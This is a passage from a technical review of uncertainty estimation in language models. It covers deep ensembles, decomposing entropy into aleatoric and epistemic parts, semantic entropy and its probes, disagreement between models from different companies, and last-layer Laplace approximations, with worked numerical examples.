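A probe could score well on this test by recognizing the type of question, so the 97.4% does not measure how well the model detects its own ignorance. The answerable questions came from existing collections such as TriviaQA, while the others were written or chosen to be unanswerable, and a person could often tell the two apart at a glance. Abstaining is also not always the right response to a subjective question, since a model can usefully describe several views. The labels are uncertain too, because a small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and a person checked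 only 15 of them.

Nobody steered Llama along this direction to see whether it would abstain more often, so the direction may play no part in whether it abstains. The prompt may matter too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave their models an explicit option to abstain and a warning to be careful, but Gemma still did not follow one set of instructions, though it followed a paraphrase of it.

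## Disagreement among separately trained models

When a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer, its activations often show little sign of the error. A separately trained model may not make the same mistake, so comparing the two models can reveal it. Unlike training a correctness probe, measuring disagreement within such an ensemble requires no answers marked right or wrong, but it cannot detect an error that every model makes.

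### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the now-standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks. Bagging, an older technique that gives each network its own random sample of the data, made their results worse, probably because each network then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples.

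On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. Ensembles also became less certain about unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

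Separately trained models should agree when the training data determine the answer, because a model that got it wrong would have a higher training loss. When the data are consistent with several answers, the one each model gives depends on chance differences between the training runs. For example, every model learns that Paris is the capital of France because that fact appears in a great many documents. The models are likely to make different guesses about which station first showed *To Serve and Protect*, since hardly any documents may mention it.

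Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested how much random differences in training affect the predictions of image classifiers. Networks that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy but disagreed about many individual images. Copies saved at different points in a single training run disagreed much less, as did copies made by randomly varying the weights of one trained network, even when the weights changed a lot. Separate training runs therefore produce a variety of predictions that variations on a single run do not, which is a problem for methods that try to imitate an ensemble with less computation.

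### Splitting entropy into two parts

Researchers usually measure an ensemble's disagreement by comparing the entropy of its averaged prediction with the entropy of its members:

entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each member's distribution is from the pooled distribution. For one member, the divergence is the sum over all answers of q × log(q ÷ p), where q is the member's probability for an answer and p is the pooled probability. Many papers call the disagreement term BALD, after a method that uses it to choose training examples.

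Suppose two models each divide their probability between answers A and B. The table shows three cases, with entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of A and B | Pooled entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at (0.9, 0.1), the other at (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Both models at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both models at (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

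If two models contradict each other with equal confidence, their average prediction is 50% for each answer, the same as if both were undecided. We can distinguish these cases by comparing the models' separate predictions, but not from a single output distribution. Researchers usually interpret disagreement between the models as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of each model's own predictions as aleatoric uncertainty.

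Disagreement can miss epistemic uncertainty when the models share an error. If the right answer is B and two models both give 90% to A, their disagreement is zero, just as it would be if A were right. If both models give 50% to each answer, the question may be ambiguous or the models may not have learned the answer, and the formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric in either case.

### Errors that agreement hides

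Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show that an ensemble's estimate of the noise in its data can include the ensemble's own errors. They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data that followed a curve. On the left, the curve wiggled rapidly and the data had almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles, so they disagreed little there, and their noise estimates included the resulting errors. The ensemble's estimates were therefore high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty in the one region where the reverse was true.

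One cause of such errors is a model too simple for the task. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models applied to a highly nonlinear problem, where an ensemble counts the members' shared error as aleatoric uncertainty. Large neural networks can represent almost any function, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that limited data and regularization still push all the members toward the same errors. They add that members trained on a single dataset don't show how the predictions would change with different data.

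Models can also agree when they have no information about the answer. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) describes data from two regions. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In the other region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which has no effect on the training examples. A single example from that region would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from the first region would.

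The best prediction for the other region is therefore 50% for each label. If training leads every network to that prediction, they agree perfectly, although the uncertainty is entirely epistemic and as large as it can be. Young also analyzed networks that fit a fixed dataset exactly, and found that the variance of their predictions depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses. These proofs concern simplified models, and a language model that sees most of its training text once may fit neither case. But users often ask about things the training text doesn't settle, such as events after it was collected, and models could well learn the same noncommittal response to them.

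Disagreement can also be worse at ranking errors in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five world models trained from different random seeds. World models predict the results of an agent's actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations close to the training data but only 0.03 in situations further away. This is consistent with the results for digits and letters, because an ensemble may show more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones and still be unable to rank which of its predictions on the unfamiliar inputs are worst.

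### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's epistemic uncertainty shows up as disagreement with other models. They used prediction loss rather than entropy, so that errors the models share are not attributed to the text itself.

Pooling several models' predictions usually lowers the loss. The researchers call this reduction the spread:

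spread = average loss of the members − loss of the pooled prediction

They then subtracted the irreducible loss, which is the aleatoric part, to get the members' epistemic loss. It has two parts:

average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (pooled loss − irreducible loss)

The spread of an ensemble's predictions comes from differences between its members, so it doesn't measure any error they all share.

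For pooling, the researchers mainly used geometric averages, which average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose B is the only right answer, so the irreducible loss is 0. The two models that contradict each other then have losses of −log(0.1) = 2.303 and −log(0.9) = 0.105, with an average of 1.204. The pooled prediction gives B 50%, for a loss of 0.693. The spread is the average loss minus the pooled loss, or 0.511, so 42% of the epistemic loss is visible. For two models that both give 90% to A, the average loss and the pooled loss are both 2.303, so none of the epistemic loss is visible.

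With geometric averages, the spread is also an average KL divergence, but in the opposite direction, from the pool to the members. For one member, it is the sum over all answers of pooled probability × log(pooled probability ÷ the member's probability). The change of direction is why the spread is 0.511 here, while the disagreement in the entropy formula is 0.368. The two measures get closer as the members' predictions become more similar, and they followed much the same trends in the experiments.

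Epistemic loss measures only missing knowledge if the models are calibrated. Otherwise it also includes error from badly scaled probabilities. When the researchers tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. This suggests that the base models in the study were well calibrated, though small gains can't rule out subtler calibration errors. The result doesn't carry over to chat models, which Nakkiran and colleagues found were often no longer calibrated after reinforcement learning. Spread also covers every token of the text, so it includes disagreement about wording that doesn't affect whether a claim is true.

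### How spread changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 ensembles of public models, whose members had from 7 million to 671 billion parameters, and in small models they trained themselves. In some ensembles, the members differed only in their random seed. Others combined related models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. The test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, so the models were less likely to have seen it in training.

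Spread fell slowly as models grew, following a power law:

spread ∝ N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

Here N is the number of parameters in each member. Each tenfold increase in N reduced the spread by 17% to 37%, while the invisible loss fell faster, by roughly 32% to 53%. Spread changed little with more preceding text beyond the first few tokens, or with more training data after an early phase. It shrank most slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, which may be why it fell so slowly overall.

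The share of epistemic loss that showed up as disagreement therefore rose while disagreement fell. In Delphi, a family of open models, disagreement fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte of text as model size increased from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, but the share rose from 9% to 14%. Across all the public ensembles whose members differed only in their random seed, the share was between 5% and 15%, so most of what these models had failed to learn did not show up as disagreement.

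Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives a visible share of about 13% to 33%, depending on the family. The upper figure comes from the Qwen pairs, whose members differed in training data and methods as well as seeds. The highest figure for the other families is about 20%. This is a long extrapolation, because a trillion parameters is about 100 times the size of the largest models in the Delphi ensembles.

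These shares depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The researchers estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte by finding the value that best fitted the losses of models of many sizes. They considered values from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. The upper limit is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, since a perfect predictor must do at least as well as an existing model. Their published results for Delphi imply the following visible shares:

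| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Delphi, 447 million parameters | Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

An irreducible loss of 0 is implausible because it would mean that a perfect predictor could foresee every word. But the table shows that the rise could be slight, and that it would reverse if the true irreducible loss were low enough. For the public families, that threshold is between 0.14 and 0.20. Across the plausible range of irreducible loss, the projected share at a trillion parameters runs from 10% to 42%.

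The researchers also estimated epistemic loss without this assumption, by measuring how far each model's predictions were from a stronger model's. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families, although its level depended on which stronger model they used. In the larger public models, spread also predicted this distance better than a probe did.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported power laws for uncertainty estimated with ensembles and Bayesian methods in vision and language tasks. It concluded that even very large datasets usually leave a significant amount of epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such laws describe only the visible part of this uncertainty. If so, the total is larger than the amount Rosso and colleagues measured, and their conclusion is, if anything, too cautious.

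### The cost of independent members

Training two models of the same size takes about as much computation as training one model twice that size on the same data. In most of the comparisons by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the larger single model predicted text better than the pair, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew. Their fitted laws imply that pairs would eventually predict better. For the Pythia family with a fixed amount of training data, this would happen at between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For the DataDecide family with equal training computation, it would happen at between 20 billion and 750 billion. These ranges are too wide to be much help in planning, and for now the main reason to train a second model would be to estimate uncertainty.

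Late branching reduces the cost. Developers train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training each copy with the remaining data in a different order. The researchers tested this with models of up to 170 million parameters and compared the spread of the copies with that of fully independent models:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first 1% of training reduces the spread by about 11%, and sharing half reduces it by about 63%. For a pair of models, sharing half of training saves only a quarter of the computation, which is a poor trade for that much spread. The formula also predicts an 82% loss when the models share 90% of training, but the experiments only went up to 62.5%. The formula can't hold up to 100%, because models that share all their training are identical and have no spread, but it predicts that 14% of the spread would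 remain.

Many language model ensembles save compute by training only LoRA adapters on top of one fixed model, so every member has the same pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models after 62.5% of training and trained two adapters for each on the remaining data. The spread between the adapters was two to four times smaller than between copies that had updated all their weights, and only about 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models. Larger adapters lowered the members' loss, but even the largest produced less than half the spread of the copies that had updated all their weights.

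The size of this reduction is uncertain for the adapters people use in practice. The models were small, each setting had only one pair, and the adapters were trained with a different procedure from the full copies. The adapters also continued general training, whereas developers mostly use LoRA to teach a model a particular task. Other researchers have reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared these ensembles with fine-tuned models that also shared their pretraining, so the comparison can't show diversity that all the members lost by starting from the same model.

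Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, provide separate evidence that models with the same pretraining share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used one reward model to pick the best of many outputs, then had other reward models score that output. Those with the same pretraining as the first model overrated it too, and they agreed with each other much more than reward models with different pretraining did. Separate fine-tuning was not enough to remove the errors that came from pretraining. Models from different developers do not share a pretraining run, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

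Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding it while training late-branched copies. Spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members also became less accurate, which canceled 93% to 106% of the gain. Most of the new disagreement came from errors that training had introduced, so it was a poor indicator of what the models had failed to learn before.

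### Why larger models disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls the decline in disagreement "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and explains it differently. He starts with an ensemble whose members are ensembles. As these member ensembles get larger, their average predictions converge, so they stop disagreeing with each other. The models inside each one can still disagree as much as before.

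Suppose two groups each contain one model that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and one that predicts (0.1, 0.9). Both groups average to (0.5, 0.5), so the groups agree perfectly. Someone who saw only the group averages would conclude that the question was ambiguous, even though every model gave one answer a probability of 0.9. The total entropy is still 0.693, but all of it looks aleatoric.

Kirsch showed the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. He grouped them into ensembles of increasing size and tested them on pictures of house numbers. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank, and the AUROC for telling the unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones gradually fell.

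His more speculative proposal is that a single large network also works by averaging over many internal components. Ensembles of wider networks would then disagree less, for the same reason that ensembles of larger groups do. In networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement did fall as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. The idea also has some theoretical support, since under certain conditions infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their starting weights. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. When these have more parameters than they need to fit the data, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

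Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He trained ten masks for one wide digit classifier, each of which kept only some of the classifier's weights. The ten resulting models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but some disagreement was expected because the training explicitly rewarded differences between the masks. The recovered ensemble was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch accepts that these results do not prove his explanation, and he did not test language models.

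Kirsch agrees with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that disagreement shrinks as models grow, but internal averaging alone does not explain the language-model results well. If doubling a model's size were like doubling the number of independent models in a group, spread would fall by about half with each doubling. In language models, it fell by only 5% to 13%. Averaging also removes differences between models but not their shared errors, so it should reduce the share of epistemic loss that is visible as disagreement. The estimated share grew, which suggests that larger language models also correct many errors that smaller ones have in common. Internal averaging could still account for part of the decline in spread.

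Disagreement can still be a useful warning sign when there is less of it. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, because ranking depends on how disagreement on one input compares with disagreement on another. Lower disagreement causes more trouble for a fixed threshold. A threshold that flags the riskiest tenth of answers in an ensemble of small models could flag far fewer in an ensemble of large ones, so developers would need to choose a new threshold whenever they change the size of the models.

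## Comparing answers from repeated samples and from different models

Training several language models just to compare them is expensive, so researchers look for disagreement among answers from existing models. They either ask one model the same question a few times or ask a few models trained by different companies. The two methods measure different things.

### Ten samples are not ten models

Ten samples from one model come from the same output distribution, so the differences between them show how widely that model spreads its probability over possible answers. The samples can help estimate the entropy of one ensemble member, but not its disagreement with other models.

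A model that puts 99% of its probability on one wrong answer will give that answer ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Those samples agree as much as samples from a model that consistently gives the right answer, and drawing more would not distinguish the two models.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often an answer that a model gives repeatedly is wrong. Students in a graduate course sampled 50 answers to each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of these 50-answer runs, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those consistent runs its most common answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of its consistent runs. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would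 inflate both error rates.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known score based on repeated samples. Semantic entropy measures how much one model's answers differ in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small language model trained to recognize implication makes these judgments. In a check of 300 answers, it matched human labels 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.
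3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that needs only the sampled text. It uses each group's share of the samples as that group's probability, and it performed about as well as the original.

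Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about which station first showed *To Serve and Protect*. Six name one station, three name another and one names a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The entropy over the stations named would be 0 if all ten answers named the same station and 2.30 if each named a different one. An entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30 if the model phrased every answer differently, even if all ten named the same station.

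Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answered them several times.

The grouping can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The procedure put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

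Grouping by meaning is also unnecessary when answers are numbers or option letters. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) counted matching answers among five samples. This count predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80 for two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. It did about as well as semantic entropy, but that result was nearly guaranteed because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match.

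Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not help when a model has learned a mistake and repeats it.

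### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

Better statistical methods can reduce the amount of sampling required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) went further and trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single activation.

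For each training question, the researchers recorded an activation while the model gave its most likely answer. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the cutoff that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation. Nobody had to mark answers as right or wrong, so any suitable set of questions could serve as training data.

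The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they used activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these questions can have few different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the type of question.

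A further test makes it less likely that the probes only recognize types of question. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

On unfamiliar tasks, semantic entropy probes predicted errors better than correctness probes did, but not as well as actual sampling. Like sampling, even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss any error the model repeats every time.

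### Comparing a model with its peers

Another company's model may not repeat the same error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea that needs only the text of the answers. It measures the similarity of two answers by turning each into a vector that represents its meaning and taking the cosine similarity between the vectors. For the model under assessment, the score has three parts:

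within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

cross-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model uncertainty

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, so the similarity between its own answers is 1, and the average similarity to other models' answers is 0.4. Its within-model uncertainty is 0 and its cross-model uncertainty is 0.6, for a total of 0.6. A second model has the same average similarity to other models' answers, but the similarity between its own answers is 0.7. Its within-model and cross-model uncertainties are both 0.3, so the total is again 0.6.

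Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (the within-model part) and epistemic uncertainty (the cross-model part), but the within-model part cancels out. The total therefore measures only how much a model's answers differ from those of the other models. The labels are also imprecise, because one model's answers cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

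The main experiments used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The researchers chose models of similar ability so that they could reasonably give each one equal weight. The total used two answers from each model, and the within-model score used ten answers from one model, so both used ten answers. A larger Llama model graded the answers.

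The ten tasks included question answering, math, translation and summarization. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors on seven of them, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Within-model, ten samples | Cross-model part alone | Total, two samples from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
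| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The total did better than repeated sampling on average in all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. Each task had only 100 questions, so the gains are more reliable where the models made more errors. They got 29 to 42 questions wrong in HotpotQA, but only 3 to 7 in CoQA. The translation figures are also less certain because there were few wrong answers, and a separate set of averages in the paper puts them far lower, below chance.

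When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and models, AUROC rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. This smaller gain may be closer to what a developer would see in a system that receives many kinds of questions.

Cross-model uncertainty was most useful where repeated sampling from one model fails. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model uncertainty than right ones. Taking more samples from one model did not provide the same benefit. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 samples from one model gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93.

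Larger commercial models also benefited. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose substantially for GPT-4o, from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still too close to chance to be much use.

Running five models need not take longer than running one. On a single graphics processor, five models took longer than one (392 seconds versus 244), mainly because the software had to load each model in turn. With a processor for each model, the five took about 78 seconds.

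### Why one right answer helps

Comparing models works best when their correct answers are worded similarly and their wrong answers differ. Factual questions and simple translations often meet both conditions. A news article has many good summaries, so two models can write quite different ones without either being wrong. The cross-model part alone was therefore close to chance on XSum. The total still did better than sampling on average, but it did slightly worse for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which wrote acceptable summaries far more often than the other models.

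Disagreement can be hard to measure even when a question has only one right answer. Every GSM8K problem has one correct number, but the models wrote out their reasoning and the similarity measure compared the whole text, so two correct solutions that used different methods could look like disagreement. Comparing only the final numbers might work better, though Hamidieh and colleagues did not report testing this.

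The method can also penalize a model for being more accurate than the others, because disagreeing with them is a good sign when most of them are wrong. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 with its own samples to 0.63 with the total.

### Whether different companies' models share errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Comparing two models fails to reveal an error only if both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (a 2026 paper) separately measures how often both models are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose that, of the questions at least one model gets wrong, both get half wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer to 60% of that half. The comparison will then miss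 the error on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the questions that at least one model gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

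Models from the same developer agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more than developer on the first, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. Comparing answers from different companies' models therefore helps less as the models become more accurate.

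Studies from 2026 found similar overlap in newer models. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Their general preferences among the options predicted a rate of 27% to 38%. Each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

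Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models would agree on a wrong written answer. They offer only a few wrong options, often designed to be tempting, whereas a date or a name can be wrong in many ways. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing the answers would still have raised a warning.

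True-or-false claims leave no room for different wrong answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, it drops to 6.8%.

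Gorbett and colleagues judged the claims with linear probes on the activations of 15 open models from five families. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy therefore matters more than family when choosing a second model.

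Activations can reveal some errors that two models agree on. Among claims that both models accepted, a classifier trained on activations identified the false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, which fell to about 0.65 on datasets outside its training data. The classifier worked as well with activations from one model as with activations from both, so it did not depend on comparing the two.

Shared errors also limit how much each extra model adds. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation r, averaging N of them is equivalent to averaging N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in rough numerical estimates have a correlation of 0.591 between different models and 0.906 between samples from the same model. At those correlations, 30 different models are equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates,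 and 30 samples from one model are equivalent to 1.1.

These measurements show that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. The gains that Hamidieh and colleagues found still stand, because they measured them against correct answers, which already accounts for any mistakes the models shared. A more serious worry is that the gains may not hold for stronger models, since most of the evidence for comparing models comes from small ones, and Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more as accuracy rises.

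### Examining the content of a disagreement

Counting votes treats every 3–2 split alike, whether the two dissenters have weak arguments or have noticed a fact that the majority missed. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) tested whether such differences help predict when the majority is right.

In the main experiments, five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered each question under different instructions, such as to act as a devil's advocate or a systematic checker. When they disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and rated how much evidence the majority and minority shared, whether the minority added anything new, how strong the minority's argument was and how certain the majority sounded. It also noted how complex the reasoning was and where the two sides diverged. Logistic regression combined these judgments with the vote count to estimate the chance that the majority was right.

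Over four sets of questions, DiscoUQ raised the average AUROC from 0.770 for vote counting to 0.802. It did better on three sets and worse on the fourth, which contained science questions. ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.036, but this comparison favored DiscoUQ because Jiang had fitted it to answers marked right or wrong and had not adjusted the vote count in this way. The method carried over well to new sets of questions: the average AUROC was the same when Jiang trained it on three sets and tested it on the remaining one.

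The five copies share one set of weights, so most of these results concern varied samples from a single model. In a smaller test, Jiang used teams that mixed Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B. The mixed teams disagreed less often, but their disagreements were more informative. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of simple vote counting rose from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 that the full analysis achieved with Qwen alone. Applying the full analysis to the mixed team raised the AUROC only to 0.904.

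On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the analysis improved on vote counting by 0.059 for the Qwen team but only 0.012 for the mixed team. Examining the content of disagreement may therefore partly make up for a lack of different models. It helps little when all five answers agree, because there is no minority argument to examine.

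## Bayesian last layers and adapters

An ensemble needs several trained models, whereas Bayesian methods start from one and estimate which other weight values would have fitted the training data about as well. If models with those weights give different answers to a question, the training data did not determine the answer.

### Averaging over plausible weights

Training normally ends with a single value for every weight. In Bayesian prediction, each possible setting of the weights has a probability instead, called its posterior probability. This is proportional to how well the setting explains the training data, multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand (its prior probability). The prediction is an average over all the settings:

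P(answer) = Σ P(answer given the weights) × P(weights given the training data)

Suppose only three settings of the weights are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67, whereas the most plausible setting alone gives 0.9. The entropy formula for ensembles also works here, with settings of the weights in place of separate models.

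Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the training loss. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves from its trained value, the more closely the data determine that weight, and the narrower the Gaussian is in that direction. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which reviews the method and provides software for it, found that it matched other approximations with much less computation. Developers can also apply it to a model they have already trained.

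The Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers therefore treat nearly all the weights as fixed and model uncertainty only in the last layer or a small adapter. The average then leaves out uncertainty about the fixed weights, which hold most of what the model learned in pretraining. The alternative weight settings in the average also lie close to one trained solution, and Fort and colleagues found that the predictions of such variations differ less than those of separately trained networks.

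### The last-layer Laplace method

The simplest case is a yes-or-no output. The last layer multiplies the final activation h by a vector of weights to get a single number, the logit, and the sigmoid function turns the logit into the probability of "yes". Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyzed what happens when these weights are uncertain:

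1. Let the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ (the trained values) and covariance S. The logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean m = μ·h and variance v = h′Sh, where h′ is h written as a row.
2. The averaged probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. But the sigmoid of a logit a is close to Φ(a√(π/8)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.
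3. The average of Φ does have an exact formula. Φ already describes a comparison with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the uncertain logit adds more Gaussian noise, of variance πv/8. The average is therefore Φ(m√(π/8) ÷ √(1 + πv/8)).
4. Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives

averaged probability ≈ sigmoid(m ÷ √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose h has only two dimensions, the trained weights are (2, 2), and S is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 10.

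| Activation h | Mean m | Variance v | Ordinary probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
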